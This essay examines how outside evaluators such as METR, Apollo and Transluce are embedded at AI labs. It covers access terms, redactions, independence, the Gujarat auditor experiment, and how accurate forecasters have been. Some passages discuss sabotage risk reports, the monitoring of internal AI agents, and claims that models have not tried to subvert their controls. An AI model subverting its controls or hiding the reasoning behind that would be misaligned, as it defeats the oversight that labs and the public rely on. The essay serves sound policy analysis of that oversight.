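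Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Its conditions are that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Dependence is probably easier to check for a small charity than for a large consultancy with many clients.

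METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were on weaker terms, because Anthropic could veto their publication. A veto makes favourable reviews harder to trust. Suppose reviewers approve of six reports and criticise four, and the lab blocks three of the critical reviews. Readers then see seven reviews, six of them favourable. Under the new terms, Anthropic can still remove non-public information, but METR can disclose the removal and whether any findings depend heavily on the missing information.

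The earlier reviews were still useful. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the full text of its report and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which METR considered reasonable. A draft of the review listed 23 problems with the report. The published review lists 12, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the original 23.

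OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the access falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Under one restriction, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

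The table compares the main assessments. The figures for METR's autumn stay at Anthropic come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and those for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessment | People and time | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Covered only some of the monitoring |
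| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | Six days on site | Could not query the model involved in the incident |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published report |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people for four months | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
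| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Six weeks | Covers only OpenAI's own alignment tests |

### What would a good arrangement look like?

Charnock and colleagues break the design of embedded assessments into seven questions and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of AI agents inside the lab, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models are aligned |
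| How should they gather information? | Through the same systems, staff and documents as employees doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| How long should they stay? | Continuously |
| When should they do extra work? | After serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection, agreed in advance |
| What should they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter |
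| Who should hear serious concerns? | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government |

Charnock and colleagues would let the lab remove sensitive details, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. They also want the lab to publish which recommendations it will adopt.

Under continuous assessment, evaluators on site will come across trade secrets by accident, and employees will have to spend time answering their questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and making them wait before they join a competitor. A waiting period before they join the lab itself would also help, because an evaluator who hopes for a job there has a reason to assess it leniently.

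### Can evaluators be independent if the lab chooses them?

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, but it accepts large amounts of free tokens, which are credit for using AI models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. Gyges argues that the tokens are worth millions of dollars, that METR's roughly 35 employees are too few to watch a company with thousands, and that some of them have close friends at the labs, as METR has acknowledged. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes.

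Other evaluators have closer financial ties. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of the organisation's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donations came without conditions, and Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures. But an organisation that gets a third of its income from one lab's staff could lose much of that income by angering them.

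The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, would bar evaluators from being owned or governed by labs, having other significant business with them, or accepting payment that depends on their findings. The Forum also has a longer standard on independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment checks miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop evaluators from worrying about losing future access.

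That worry has a parallel among stockbrokers' analysts. Some seem to have skewed their forecasts to please company managers and received private information in return. METR does not seem to have done this, since it wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion and later questioned one of the company's threshold rulings. But an evaluator could freely criticise a lab's reasoning and still hesitate to call its models dangerous.

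#### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make outside assessors honest comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. These auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates, such as dust and soot, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

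The researchers changed the system for about half of the 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed to the results.

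The corrupt auditors in Gujarat were already outsiders, so the improvement came from changing who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. METR refuses cash, which removes one of the problems in Gujarat, but Anthropic still chose METR and controls its access. A regulator could instead keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign them to labs at random and pay them from a levy on the industry.

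Random assignment needs more evaluators than now exist. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills to staff a strong system of outside audits. Repeating a sample of the evaluators' work would be an easier first step. A second evaluator could reread 50 of the conversations that the first judged harmless, or recheck whether a filter was running on every platform. But nobody can remeasure a lab's overall risk of catastrophe the way an inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, so repeat checks would keep evaluators honest mainly about facts.

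### Can readers check the evaluators?

Cotra thinks labs' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, so she would rather have outsiders investigate the open questions about risk and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

One reason to publish is that labs could learn from each other's safety work, which they find hard to share privately. Publication would also involve scientists who stand to lose from a catastrophe but don't profit from faster progress. Cotra's third reason bears directly on accuracy. If evaluators publish only a verdict on a company, nobody can tell whether they investigated it rigorously or went easy on it. Publishing their evidence and methods would let other scientists check their work.

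METR came fairly close to this in its report on the Hugging Face break-in, although it did not publish its prompts or code. It fell much further short in November, when Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence about the pace of its research. Anthropic may have had good reason, but readers had to trust METR's judgement, which is what Cotra wanted to avoid. An evaluator's access doesn't by itself give the public anything to check, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

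Still, METR's access revealed a gap between what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately, which outsiders could not have found from the public report alone. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate of the speed-up just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

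Apollo is more willing to start from labs' claims. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or refute. One claim it will assess at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. A single documented attempt would refute this claim, which makes it far easier to check than a "very low" risk rating. Another claim, that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, is harder to test because evaluators can't count the cases they failed to detect. Cotra's objection therefore applies much more to some of these claims than to others.

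### Do labs act on what outsiders find?

An accurate warning helps only if someone acts on it, and outsiders have less power than insiders to make a lab act. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 outside evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings that suggested a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company.

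Labs may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings with no recorded response, because the study counted a response only if the company publicly linked it to the finding. A lab that quietly repaired a filter would appear to have done nothing. But outsiders can't learn from a repair they never hear about, and a lab that had acted would often have good reason to advertise it. Governments did little to make up for the labs' lack of public response. The study found policy responses to 40 of a broader set of 211 findings, and only one of those responses was binding.

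Embedding evaluators might help, since an evaluator who sits near the engineers can ask every week whether they have fixed a problem. It could also make evaluators reluctant to go public while they believe private persuasion is working.

### How well do outsiders forecast AI?

Independence and access would not make up for poor judgement. Outsiders have made many public forecasts about AI, and some can now be checked. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media.

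| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research (skilled humans score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, a test of using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, a cybersecurity test | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
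| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on research and mathematics but underestimated progress in cybersecurity. They also expected labs' revenue to grow much more slowly than it did and overestimated how much the public would worry.

Three of the questions were closer to a risk assessor's work, asking whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, though, and the forecasters had to predict OpenAI's rulings as well as its models' abilities. Some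 expected labs to play down dangerous abilities. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

Most of these people doubted that models would soon give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, even though the group was not complacent about AI. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

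People with better credentials made similar mistakes. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Its follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at about 2%, and the experts at about 9%. Across all the tournament's subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate on short-term questions. People's accuracy on these questions was unrelated to how likely they thought human extinction was, so the results can't be used to judge whose view of catastrophe to trust.

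In the Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a panel of biology and security experts put the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic that kills over 100,000 people at 0.3%. They thought the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests showed that a model had probably done so by spring 2025.

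None of these forecasters needed a reassuring answer to protect a product, but most of their errors about dangerous abilities were in the direction a lab would find convenient. Replacing a lab's assessors with outsiders may therefore remove one source of optimism and leave another. Access to unreleased models, which the forecasters lacked, might have corrected some of their mistakes. There seems to be no published comparison with labs' own staff on the same questions, so we don't know whether insiders did better.

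### Who scores the evaluators?

No outside evaluator seems to publish a running score of its own forecasts, and none of GovAI's seven questions is about evaluators' accuracy. METR does give some numbers, such as its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress, but no future event will settle whether that figure was right. In its reviews of Anthropic's reports from summer 2025, February 2026 and August 2026, METR criticised the company's arguments but agreed each time that catastrophic risk was low. We would expect this if the risk was low, but also if METR was a little too trusting, and METR's use of "low" is as hard to score as Anthropic's.

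Individual evaluators sometimes have track records elsewhere. Cotra came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. This is encouraging, but only about ten of the survey's questions had a clear answer, and luck strongly affects such a ranking.

A lab could test whether outsiders are more accurate by asking three groups to forecast the same events: its own assessors, its embedded evaluators, and outsiders who see only public information. They might estimate the chance that testers will get past a certain filter by March. Everyone would submit a probability before discussing the question, and someone outside all three groups would judge whether each event had happened.

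If staff and embedded evaluators had the same information and similar skill, any difference between their errors would probably reflect whom they worked for. Comparing the embedded evaluators with the other outsiders would show how much the access helped. The lab would need a few hundred questions to detect a modest difference, which could take a year or two. It should also track the forecasts over time. If the embedded evaluators' forecasts moved steadily closer to the staff's without becoming more accurate, the evaluators would probably be losing their independence.
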